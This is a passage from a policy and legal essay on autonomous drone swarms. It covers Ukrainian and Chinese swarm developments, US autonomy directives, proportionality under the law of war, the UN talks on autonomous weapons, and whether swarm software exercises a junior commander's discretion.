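CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* judges that nobody has yet fielded full autonomy on a single drone. This is consistent with the reports about Swarmer, because two bomber drones can coordinate which goes first even if a person has chosen the zone and approved the attack.

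That judgement is harder to reconcile with CSIS's own paper on Russia, which says that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". The Russia paper seems to assess whether people can control a drone after launch, and the other paper whether the drone can do a pilot's job. A V2U without a modem is certainly beyond human control after launch, but that doesn't mean it can reliably do everything a pilot would do. A drone that dived at a market because it couldn't recognise a military target would be beyond human control but not very capable. The cautious judgement is the better guide to the technology, though the lack of human control matters more to the people a drone might hit.

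The sceptics have the better evidence on scale. Fink and Westlake say that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 missions since April 2024, or roughly 3,300 a month. Ukraine verified about 257,000 drone strikes in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). The comparison is rough, since a mission may include several strikes or none. But even if every Swarmer mission had involved a coordinated group and one strike, an average month's missions would account for little more than 1% of October's total.

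Cost is one reason. Sine's chief executive, Andrii Chulyk, estimates that a drone able to find and destroy a target as part of a swarm would cost $2,000 to $3,000. A piloted night-flying drone that can lock on to a target costs about $700, so a unit could buy three or four of those instead. Sine, which sells the automation, argues that one automated drone can replace up to ten simpler ones on difficult missions. Chulyk also says that 70–80% of the current need for autonomy is in reconnaissance, where a drone can fly itself to an observation post while the pilot only turns the camera.

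Some Ukrainian analysts told The Economist that mature swarms of tens of drones were still two or three years away, mainly because the radio networks are hard to scale up. Ukraine could measure how quickly that changes, because its specialists already verify the drone strikes that units record in Delta. They could also record whether a pilot or the group's software chose which drone attacked.

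## Chinese drone swarms and the idea of intelligentized warfare

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have not fought a major war since 1979, so their swarms have no combat record. Outsiders learn about them mainly from state television, manufacturers, published research and articles by officers. Those officers call the kind of war they are preparing for *intelligentized warfare*.

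### From informatized to intelligentized warfare

Chinese theorists usually describe warfare as moving from mechanized to informatized to intelligentized. Mechanized warfare favours the side with better tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatized warfare favours the side that best links them through sensors and networks. In 2013, the PLA's Academy of Military Science listed materials, energy and information as the essential elements of war, according to the research institute of Japan's defence ministry (NIDS, 2022). Intelligentized warfare adds software that does part of the interpreting and deciding.

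In the valley, an informatized force would put the launcher on the captain's map. An intelligentized force would also have software to rate the launcher's urgency as a target and propose or assign drones to attack it.

The armed forces' newspaper, PLA Daily (2020), describes informatized war as having the human in the loop and intelligentized war as having data in the loop. The passage is about processing intelligence, which it says machines should lead and people should assist. A person could therefore still approve each attack, even with data in the loop.

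The usual argument for the change is speed. PLA Daily (2021) gives the time needed to observe, decide and act as three days in the 1991 Gulf War, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones over Nagorno-Karabakh had made the process almost instantaneous. The newspaper concludes that commanders who rely only on experience are too slow. But these times include getting a weapon to the target. A drone that carries both a camera and a missile shortens the process even if its pilot takes as long to decide as before.

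According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the PLA had not yet adopted a definition of intelligentization in 2021. Articles on the subject are therefore better read as proposals than as doctrine. Xi Jinping did support the general direction in 2022, when he called on the PLA to "accelerate the development of unmanned intelligent combat forces", in the China Maritime Studies Institute translation published with *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang 2024).

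### How much would the machines decide?

Some authors would give swarms a lot of discretion. In *关注无人精确毁伤作战*, a PLA Daily article on precision strikes by uncrewed forces, Wang and Yan (2026) want swarms to depend less on orders from the rear and to get better at judging situations, allocating tasks and attacking by themselves.

The swarm Wang and Yan describe would come close to passing all five tests of command. It would regroup and reassign its drones as the battle changed, and sacrifice cheap drones to break through defences. If it lost drones or radio links, the remaining drones would fill the gaps and continue. Individual drones would also make decisions. The swarm may not pass the test of ranking goals, because people may still set the targets' values. Wang and Yan are arguing for what the PLA should build, so their article isn't evidence that the PLA has such a swarm.

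PLA officers and scholars also disagree about how much AI should decide above the level of the swarm. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026) reports that Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, wants AI to automate decisions in real time. Other scholars, writing in the same military journal as Zhu, want algorithms to help commanders process information and draw up plans. *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (Takshashila Institution, 2026) reports that Wang Ronghui, a well-known PLA scholar, argues that winning takes human initiative and creativity.

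China's official line favours keeping human commanders in charge. War on the Rocks' *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* reports on a search of more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Articles that gave the human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share of AI articles containing this assurance grew from about 4.7% to 6.1%.

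The counts rely on keywords, including "human-in-the-loop" to identify the assurance, so an article like the one from 2020, which used that phrase for the older kind of war, could be miscounted. The newspaper is also an official organ, so the counts reflect the position the institution authorises rather than what its officers believe.

### From 67 drones to 200

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned defence company, flew most of the early large swarms. By its own count, it flew 67 fixed-wing drones together in 2016, 119 in 2017 and 200 in 2018. In 2020 it tested a lorry with 48 launch tubes for small attack drones. Video of the test also showed a helicopter releasing drones.

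In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the PLA's National University of Defence Technology and said one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. NDTV's *Chinese Army Showcases 200-Drone Swarm Controlled By Single Operator* relays the claim from the South China Morning Post. The drones reportedly divided scouting, jamming, decoy and attack roles among themselves. Xiang Xiaojia, a researcher at the university, said they coordinated through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation", which suggests distributed agreement rather than a central planner.

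CETC had reported flying 200 drones eight years earlier, so the size of the swarm was not new. The more interesting claims are that one operator was enough and that the drones changed roles. The significance of the first claim depends on what the operator did, because starting a prepared plan for 200 drones is much easier than watching each of them.

On 25 March CCTV broadcast a demonstration of Atlas, a CETC system with a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports that each launcher carries 48 drones and one command vehicle can handle 96. The launcher had appeared at the Zhuhai air show in 2024. Wu's *「阿特拉斯」無人機蜂群作戰系統首亮相 單人可操控96架* describes the demonstration, in which technicians set up three similar-looking targets and the swarm had to strike the one representing a command vehicle.

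The launcher fires a drone every three seconds, so emptying it takes about two minutes and twenty seconds. Crews can choose the order, for example scouts first, then jammers, then attack drones. At 30 metres a second, the drones would be 90 metres apart. A timer could produce this orderly stream, so it is not evidence of coordination.

### What the broadcasts can and cannot show

SlashGear notes that everything known about Atlas comes from Chinese state media and state-affiliated experts. Even if the footage is genuine and unedited, it does not settle the most important claims.

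| Claim | What a viewer can see | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| One person controls the swarm | One technician at a screen | A record of every order, including those from launch and safety crews |
| The swarm picks the right target | Drones hitting it | Repeated runs with the targets moved around |
| Drones change roles in flight | Labels changing on a display | Message logs and unannounced losses |
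| Drones coordinate under jamming | Drones in formation | Interference measured at each drone, with the same mission flown unjammed |

A swarm choosing randomly among three targets would be right a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row would happen by luck only about once in 243 attempts, provided nobody had given the drones the command vehicle's location in advance.

The claims about jamming are also ambiguous. In a CCTV video, CETC's engineers say that "even with zero signal, they still know how to complete the mission together", according to the English version in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). "Zero signal" could just mean that the swarm has lost contact with its operator. Ekonomim's *Çin'den otonom dron sürüsü gösterisi*, a second-hand account of the January broadcast, mentions that kind of failure and says the drones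 still cooperate after the command link is cut. DARPA reported a similar result from its CODE tests in 2018.

The stronger claim is that the drones can coordinate without radio contact with one another. In Wu's account, Zhang Wei of CETC says that they can interact without communications, but he describes jam-proof navigation without satellites as something to be developed. Xiang said that his university's drones had kept planning routes and searching under electromagnetic interference. That interference may have cut every link between them or only slowed their messages.

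Swarms remain vulnerable. A later CCTV broadcast showed a drill by the PLA's 75th Group Army in which defenders used lasers and microwave systems to break up an approaching swarm's formation before interceptor drones and guns attacked the rest (Feng, 2026, *China's state television airs rare footage of PLA anti-drone laser, microwave equipment*). The attacking drones may have been much simpler than Atlas's, so the drill doesn't refute CETC's claims. But the army evidently trains on the assumption that electronic attack can disrupt a swarm.

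In September, CETC's research institute wrote that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and that a swarm should be judged on abilities such as survivability, situational awareness and decision-making (Liang, 2026, *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*). This advice would be easier to follow if CETC published its own results on those measures.

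### Ten drones in a bamboo forest

In *Swarm of micro flying robots in the wild* (2022), Zhou Xin and colleagues at Zhejiang University flew ten palm-sized drones through a bamboo forest without satellite positioning or a central computer. Each drone mapped nearby obstacles with its own camera, planned a path and broadcast it to the others. It then adjusted its route and speed to avoid the bamboo and the other drones' planned paths. Calculating a new path took a few milliseconds.

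The flights are good evidence that drones can share a cluttered space without a pilot for each one. They are weaker evidence of how the drones would perform in combat, because nobody jammed the broadcasts and the drones didn't have to divide targets among themselves.

Later work did not need the broadcasts. In *Learning vision-based agile flight via differentiable physics* (2025), researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the University of Zurich trained a small neural network to steer a drone using depth images from its camera. Several drones running the network avoided one another without exchanging messages. In single-drone tests, a drone got through unfamiliar, cluttered surroundings 90% of the time and reached 20 metres a second in a real forest.

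This makes part of the "zero signal" claim plausible, since drones can at least avoid collisions without transmitting. Dividing targets without messages is harder. The drones would need either a preset rule, like Brimstone's numbering, or a way to infer each other's choices by watching one another.

Chinese researchers also simulate swarms fighting each other. In a five-against-five simulation at Beihang University, the defending drones eliminated all their opponents in 5.3 seconds, according to Ekonomim. The reported time does not show how often the defenders win or how they would perform with imperfect sensors.

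### Uncrewed wingmen

China is developing jets for the same role as the US Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft. The FH-97A, which a state-owned manufacturer exhibited at Zhuhai in 2022, is meant to accompany crewed fighters. In November 2025 the PLA Air Force released video of the GJ-11, a stealthy attack drone, flying alongside a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic-warfare aircraft. At the Beijing parade in September 2025, according to Tiền Phong's *Trung Quốc thừa nhận tình trạng binh sĩ không biết dùng*, the PLA displayed at least four types of drone that CCTV said could coordinate autonomously.

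A parade shows that an airframe exists, and the November video shows that the GJ-11 can fly in formation, but neither shows which orders a pilot can give or what the drone decides after receiving them. PLA Daily (2023) gives a clearer account of the intended division of work, in which uncrewed aircraft keep formation, avoid threats and carry out tasks assigned by the crewed aircraft with relative autonomy. The newspaper also said that existing uncrewed platforms had little autonomy, and there has been too little public evidence since then to show how much that has changed.

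### Human control in official statements

On 11 March 2026, two weeks before the Atlas broadcast, Chinese defence ministry spokesman Jiang Bin called for all relevant weapon systems to be under human control, according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). In the ministry's own text, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*, he warns against letting algorithms hold the power of life and death. He was answering a question about American military AI, so he was partly criticising a rival. In Wu's report on Atlas, by contrast, Zhang looks forward to large mixed groups of drones that make the final decisions themselves.

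China's 2022 working paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons describes acceptable systems as ones that people can suspend at any time. It describes unacceptable ones as systems that are lethal, operate throughout the task without human control, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and can learn to expand their abilities beyond what people expect. On the usual reading, a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable.

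A swarm that kept attacking after losing contact with its operator would fit neither category well. Nobody could suspend it while the link was down, so it wouldn't meet the condition for an acceptable system. But if it attacked only approved targets and didn't learn in flight, it would lack two features of an unacceptable one. The official position therefore doesn't clearly rule out the kind of swarm that CETC advertises.

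### Wide freedom or central control?

One reading is that the PLA intends to give groups of machines wide freedom to act. PLA writers call for it, Xi wants faster development, and manufacturers advertise swarms that need little or no contact with people.

There is also a lot of evidence of caution. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study by Georgetown University's research centre CSET, found that many Chinese experts worried about untrustworthy AI attacking friendly forces, killing civilians or escalating a war. Many of them favour military AI that they can trust, so they object to unreliable systems rather than to autonomy in principle. PLA Daily's *透视智能化作战指挥的不确定性* (2026) argues that AI has made uncertainty in command harder to see but hasn't removed it. In May, according to Tiền Phong, the newspaper complained that soldiers in some units distrusted new equipment and that others stored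 it away like treasure. It didn't say how many units had these problems.

The PLA's habit of central control is another reason for doubt. In *China Bets Big on Military AI*, Bresnick thinks this habit may limit the use of AI that supports commanders' decisions. DroneXL's *China's PLA Studies Ukraine's Delta, but Its Officers Still Ask First* (2026) reports that PLA Daily writers argued in November 2026 that drone warfare was too fast for China's chain of command, citing Ukraine's Delta. But it also reports that American analysts doubted the Communist Party would let officers decide for themselves.

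However, a party that doesn't trust junior officers might still trust software. Officers can disobey or use their freedom for their own ends, whereas headquarters can set a swarm's targets and limits in advance. Giving discretion to the swarm instead of the lieutenant would then leave the centre's authority intact. War on the Rocks also links autonomy to distrust, in discussing the purges that had reduced the PLA's top commission to Xi and one officer who had never commanded troops in the field. It suggests that Xi distrusts his commanders and hopes machines can compensate for them. This is an inference about his motives, but it explains how central control and machine autonomy could grow together.

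The arrangement would work only while the centre's instructions suited the situation, which is hardest to ensure when communications fail. CSET reports that several Chinese analysts doubt the PLA could maintain communications in a high-intensity conflict. Commanders who cannot count on a link must decide before launch whether drones that lose contact should return or continue the attack. The swarms shown on Chinese television are built to continue, though the broadcasts don't establish that the PLA would use them that way in a war.

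## Is a swarm one weapon system? Policy and law

China's working paper sorts autonomous weapons by their features, such as whether people can suspend them. How US policy applies depends first on what counts as one weapon system. A missile is clearly one system, but it is much less clear whether eight drones, a program that assigns their tasks and a captain at a screen are one system too. The answer determines which officials have to approve the group before anyone uses it.

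### What the US definitions cover

The Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons" with the related equipment, services and personnel it needs to be self-sufficient. So one weapon system can contain many weapons, and it normally includes people. If the captain's strike drones cannot find a launcher without the scout, they are not self-sufficient, which is some reason to treat the whole group as one system.

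The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses that definition and adds others. A weapon system is *autonomous* if, once activated, it can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could override it. A *semi-autonomous* weapon system engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model.

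The group is semi-autonomous if the captain picks out the launcher in last night's photograph, and autonomous if the captain approves "rocket launchers" in general and the drones find some.

However, a semi-autonomous system may also prioritise the selected targets and choose when to fire. Suppose the captain selects ten targets, and the group controller decides which targets get two drones, which get none and which drones to risk. The group would still be semi-autonomous under the directive, although the controller would be dividing resources and accepting losses, two of the five tests of command. The directive's categories depend on who selects the targets and little on who runs the force.

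### Senior review and its exceptions

The directive requires three senior officials to approve most autonomous weapon systems before formal development, and three to approve them again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The officials must verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define that phrase or require a person to approve each attack.

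A system must also complete its engagements within a time and area that match the intentions of its commander and operator. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator. A group that has lost radio contact cannot get that input, so it must stop.

Testing has to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", which testers could easily miss if they flew the drones one at a time. A substantial change to a system's algorithms or missions can require a new senior review.

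Semi-autonomous systems and some systems that use non-lethal force are exempt from senior review. So are operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against equipment. A group of drones that shot down interceptors attacking its own scouts might therefore be exempt. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for an urgent military need. Exempt systems still need a legal review.

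The Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it counts a swarm as one weapon system or several.

### Three ways to count the captain's drones

Suppose the captain has the mixed group of one scout, two relays, a jammer, a decoy and three strike drones, and has approved launchers as a class.

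| The swarm counts as | What officials review | What they may miss | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many weapons | Each armed drone | Harm that builds up across the group | The part that selects targets may not be a weapon |
| One weapon | All eight drones and the controller | Changes after approval | Each new mix of drones may be a new system |
| Software that is itself a weapon | The controller | Poor performance with drones it was not tested on | Deciding which programs count |

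Counting each drone as a separate weapon system fits existing paperwork best, but it can mean that nothing in the swarm qualifies as an autonomous weapon. If the software controller selects a launcher as the target and sends a strike drone to its position, the drone hasn't selected a target, and the controller has no warhead. A careful lawyer would object that the directive defines an operator as a person, and no person selected that launcher. But to establish this, the lawyer has to look at the controller, which means treating it as part of the weapon system.

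Counting the group as one weapon avoids this problem but makes it harder to know when the weapon has changed. If an orchestrator accepts any mix of ten drone types, there are 1,023 possible mixes, without counting how many drones of each type take part. Officials cannot review them all, but they could approve a range, such as groups of four to twelve drones from a fixed list, and require a new review for anything outside it. The range would have to be fairly narrow, because a group's behaviour can change abruptly with its size.

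### Overhaul or update?

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande at CSIS propose the third way of counting. They would define an autonomous weapon system as "any agent" that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software that directs one. They argue that the present definition already depends on function, but that people apply it to the drone or missile, so the software that makes the choice may go unreviewed.

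The case for the CSIS definition is strongest where the Pentagon buys software separately, as it does for collaborative combat aircraft. The directive applies only to weapon systems, so a supplier could claim that its program is exempt until somebody connects it to an armed jet. Under the CSIS definition, the program would need review before then.

But Bondar and Mande also say the directive would then cover any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". That is much broader than selecting and engaging targets, because software that draws maps or chooses where the scout looks can also lead to a kill. Three busy officials could not examine all such software properly, so the narrower wording would work better.

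In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, Noah Tan argues for tightening the existing terms. In the main example, a brigade sends a swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. Tan considers it unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one, and who would be responsible if doing so broke the law.

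At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank can travel 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the drones could have to search up to 314 square kilometres. If the swarm cannot tell the original tanks from others of the same model, it is by then attacking a class of target. The Pentagon could settle this by treating the operator's selection as expired once the drones can no longer link a tank to the selected formation.

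The two proposals differ less than they seem to. Tan accepts that autonomy may come to lie in a mesh of connected platforms instead of in any one weapon, and wants the Pentagon to clarify how its terms apply. That could be enough for a group already connected to its controller, because the dictionary's definition is broad. CSIS's change would matter more for software bought by itself. Neither proposal does much about a controller that assigns drones to targets a person has already selected.

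### The 90-day order

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year afterwards.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that an ally might respond by closing its bases to US forces. An enemy would then have a reason to trigger such an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied this, and whether it had briefed allies on autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory.

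Congress was also considering putting safeguards into law. According to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill would write the existing review process into statute. It would also require records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. These could be particularly useful for swarms, since a log of each drone's movements may not explain the group's choice. The House committee's version left more to the Pentagon. As of the summer, the Senate text's passage through Congress was still uncertain.

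The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Washington Post reported that month that officials were still working on the revision. As of early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version of the directive, though the Pentagon may have finished a new one without releasing it. Vincent reports deadlines from the November memo on the Autonomous Warfare Command, but none of them is for the directive.

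### Those who "plan or decide upon an attack"

The law of war applies whatever the Pentagon decides. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty, requires member states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the protocol, but its own policy requires legal reviews. Because the article also covers means and methods, a state may have to review a group controller even if it doesn't consider the controller a weapon.

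Under Article 57 of the protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and must choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians. The rule of *proportionality* also requires them to refrain from any attack likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they expect.

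These duties fall on people. In the valley, the captain clearly decides upon the attack, and a staff officer who ranks the targets for that morning arguably helps to plan it. An engineer who set a default confidence threshold three years earlier probably did not plan any particular attack, but that threshold may determine what the drones hit, and the captain may never have seen it.

The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, but doesn't specify how many strikes, or how much time, one attack can include. If the whole 45-minute mission is one attack, the captain decided on it at launch, using information that was up to 45 minutes old by the end. If each strike is a separate attack, someone has to decide on each one. With the radio link down, nobody did so at the time, so the captain's decision at launch has to cover attacks on launchers that nobody had yet found.

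The protocol also requires an attack to stop if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that civilian harm would be excessive. The captain cannot stop drones that are out of contact, so a captain who expects to lose contact has to consider this before launching them.

### One attack or three?

Suppose three drones will certainly destroy three launchers, and the captain thinks destroying one launcher can justify at most 0.5 expected civilian deaths. The law gives commanders no such number to judge by, but using one here shows how the way of counting affects the result.

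| | Expected civilian deaths | Most the captain would accept | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launcher A, on the open slope | 0.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Launcher B, near a barn | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Launcher C, beside the farmhouse | 0.9 | 0.5 | No |
| All three as one attack | 1.2 | 1.5 | Yes |

The strike on C is excessive if judged by itself, but not if judged as part of the larger attack. Some states would count the military advantage of the whole attack. Britain declared when it joined the protocol that the advantage to consider is that of "the attack considered as a whole". Even then, the captain has to take feasible steps to reduce the harm, such as waiting for C to drive away from the farmhouse. The protocol also forbids bombarding clearly separate targets in a town or village as if they were one.

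Counting strikes separately can also be too lenient. Suppose three drones attack a single launcher at once. Each has a 60% chance of destroying it and will kill 0.25 civilians on average. The captain's standard allows 0.3 expected deaths for a 60% chance of destroying a launcher, so each strike passes. Together, the drones have a 93.6% chance of destroying the launcher, which justifies about 0.47 deaths, but they are expected to kill 0.75 civilians. Adding up the separate calculations gives an average of 1.8 launchers destroyed, although there is only one.

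A group controller could avoid both errors by checking what each extra strike adds. It would reject the strike on C and, in the other case, the second drone, which adds only 24 percentage points to the chance of success and so justifies only 0.12 deaths. This check would be too strict if the strikes were worth little separately. For example, destroying one of three bridges over a river achieves little if the enemy can still cross by either of the others. It therefore sometimes makes sense to consider an attack as a whole, but a person should decide when to do so.

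### When nobody foresaw the group's choice

If the group kills a family because several reasonable assignments combined in a way nobody foresaw, prosecuting the captain for a disproportionate attack would be difficult, because the captain did not know the harm would occur. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

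*Command responsibility* makes a commander answerable for subordinates' crimes that the commander should have prevented or punished. A program cannot commit a crime, so the doctrine fits autonomous swarms badly.

A state is responsible for the acts of its armed forces and may owe compensation if they break the law, even if no individual is guilty of a crime. But someone must still have broken the law. If everyone took all feasible precautions, any deaths may be a lawful accident, as they may be when a careful pilot makes an honest mistake.

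Blame depends largely on why nobody foresaw the result. If the armed forces had tested the group of drones thoroughly and something extraordinary happened, there may be no one to blame. If they had flown it only four times, the fault lies with whoever approved it, and perhaps with a captain who knew how little testing there had been. Military law can punish carelessness without proof that someone intended harm. Approving each part separately lets everyone say that their own part worked, so the armed forces need a named official who accepts responsibility for the group's tested range of behaviour.

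The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), supports a draft ban on using lethal autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. The ban would apply before anyone was hurt, and a commander charged with using such a weapon could not argue in defence that its behaviour was unpredictable.

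### Are armed swarms weapons of mass destruction?

Zachary Kallenborn, the researcher who wrote about Israel's swarm over Gaza, has argued since 2020 that some armed, fully autonomous swarms should count as weapons of mass destruction. Thousands of drones could kill as many people as some chemical weapons, and if their software cannot reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians, they would kill both. One person might launch ten thousand drones, whereas firing ten thousand rifles takes ten thousand people, any of whom might refuse.

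The main objection to calling a swarm a weapon of mass destruction is that each drone is a conventional weapon with a small, local effect. A UN commission's 1948 definition of the term covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons, and future weapons of comparable destructive effect. If the combined effect of many small explosions were enough to meet it, a large stock of artillery shells would qualify too. A drone can also be much more selective than nerve gas when its recognition software works.

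The argument therefore works only if a swarm counts as one weapon, and only for very large swarms. If half the drones each killed one person, it would take 20,000 drones to kill 10,000 people. The captain's eight drones fall far short of that, as does every coordinated group credibly reported in combat. Classifying swarms as weapons of mass destruction would also not in itself ban them, since no treaty bans such weapons as a class. Rules on how many armed drones one person may launch without further human decisions would address the danger more directly.

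### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which works by consensus. On 4 September 2026, its expert group agreed on a set of elements for a possible agreement.

*Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post by the legal scholar Aurel Sari on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the new wording. This wording describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological ..." that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operating it. A swarm can clearly be one system under this description.

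It is less clear where the system ends. The draft in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) required a "functionally integrated combination", which Sari explains excluded a weather station whose data a missile battery could do without. The wording has since changed. The group's chair said the new words have the same meaning, but Sari doubts it. In a network where any sensor may supply any weapon, the parts that work together can change from one strike to the next, so they may be impossible to list in advance. States might then have to review sensors and software that are not themselves weapons, just because they could contribute to an autonomous attack.

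The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because a machine may not recognise that someone is wounded or surrendering, and to limit targets to objects that are military by nature. Under the second rule, the captain's drones could still attack a rocket launcher, but not a bus that the army had used to carry troops and that might since have returned to civilian use.

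States agreed on the text but still disagreed widely. At a preparatory meeting that month, Russia said that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that states should choose their own forms of human control, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, and it wanted the November review conference to start negotiations on a protocol.

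The conference ended on 21 November without doing so. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

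Supporters of a treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as states did with the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a UN General Assembly committee that called for negotiations on an instrument. But the United States and Russia never joined the mine treaty, and they could stay out of this one too.

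## Does assigning tasks to a group amount to command?

Lawyers and diplomats mostly ask who selected a target. Whether a group controller does a commander's work is a different question. The case for saying that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Command consists largely of dividing means among goals, ranking the goals and accepting losses.
2. Group controllers do all of this during a mission.
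3. The people who supervise them cannot review these choices in time.
4. Group controllers therefore have a junior commander's discretion, without the authority or the responsibility.

### Do the premises hold?

The first premise covers three of the five tests of command and fairly describes how a lieutenant would spend 45 minutes in the valley. The two it leaves out are leading people, which drones don't need, and noticing that the orders, or the information behind them, no longer make sense.

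*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) describes how a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles on 26 September 1983. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. His instructions required him to report an attack, but he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

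Petrov doubted the system's warning and departed from his instructions, without dividing resources or ranking goals. A group controller can reject a reading only on grounds that somebody built or trained into it, so even a controller that fully satisfies the first premise has less discretion than a good junior officer.

The second premise fits the systems' designs better than their recorded performance. In DARPA's CODE flights, aircraft that had lost contact with their commander went on searching for targets and attacking them in simulation. The best evidence from combat is an unnamed Ukrainian officer's account of two Swarmer bombers deciding which of them drops its bombs, which would be only a small part of a lieutenant's job.

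Whether the third premise is true depends on the size of the group. Suppose the captain's controller recalculates its plan every second, or 2,700 times in 45 minutes, and one recalculation in a hundred moves a drone to another job. At 20 seconds each, the captain could review all 27 changes in nine minutes, provided they didn't arrive together. With a hundred drones, each changing jobs at the same rate, reviewing the roughly 340 changes would take nearly two hours.

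Commanders need information as well as time. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, operators took two hours and 20 minutes to discover that a valve had stuck open. The control room had some 2,000 alarms, Scharre writes, and the indicator for that valve had failed. Similarly, a captain who sees a drone leave the road may have a minute to object but not know why it left.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum time for human review, because an operator without at least a few seconds to think can end up approving proposals without judging them. A few seconds may be enough to recognise a tank in a picture, but hardly enough to work out which job will go undone when a drone is sent to attack it.

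A group controller can have part of a junior commander's discretion, and it has more of that discretion when the group is large or out of radio contact.

### "It only optimises what people specified"

*Human Machine Interaction in the Development Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a United States paper for the Geneva talks, treats the key issue as whether machines carry out what commanders and operators intend. On this view, one could argue that a group controller has no discretion because it has no ends of its own. The captain wants the launchers destroyed and the road watched, and the controller is a means to both.

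But a lieutenant isn't supposed to pursue personal goals either. The captain sets the lieutenant's goals, and doctrine determines much of their ranking. The lieutenant has to work out what the captain would want in a situation the captain didn't foresee, which is what armies mean by initiative. Serving someone else's goals therefore doesn't distinguish a program from a junior commander. The weights that people assign to objectives also don't always determine the plan.

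*US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) distinguishes between striking a target that the commander intends to strike and selecting and engaging targets the commander "did not know of" when activating the weapon. In the first case, the machine carries out a specific intention. In the second, the commander intended only to destroy launchers in general, and the software chose which launcher to strike, when, and with which drone.

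### Aegis and Patriot

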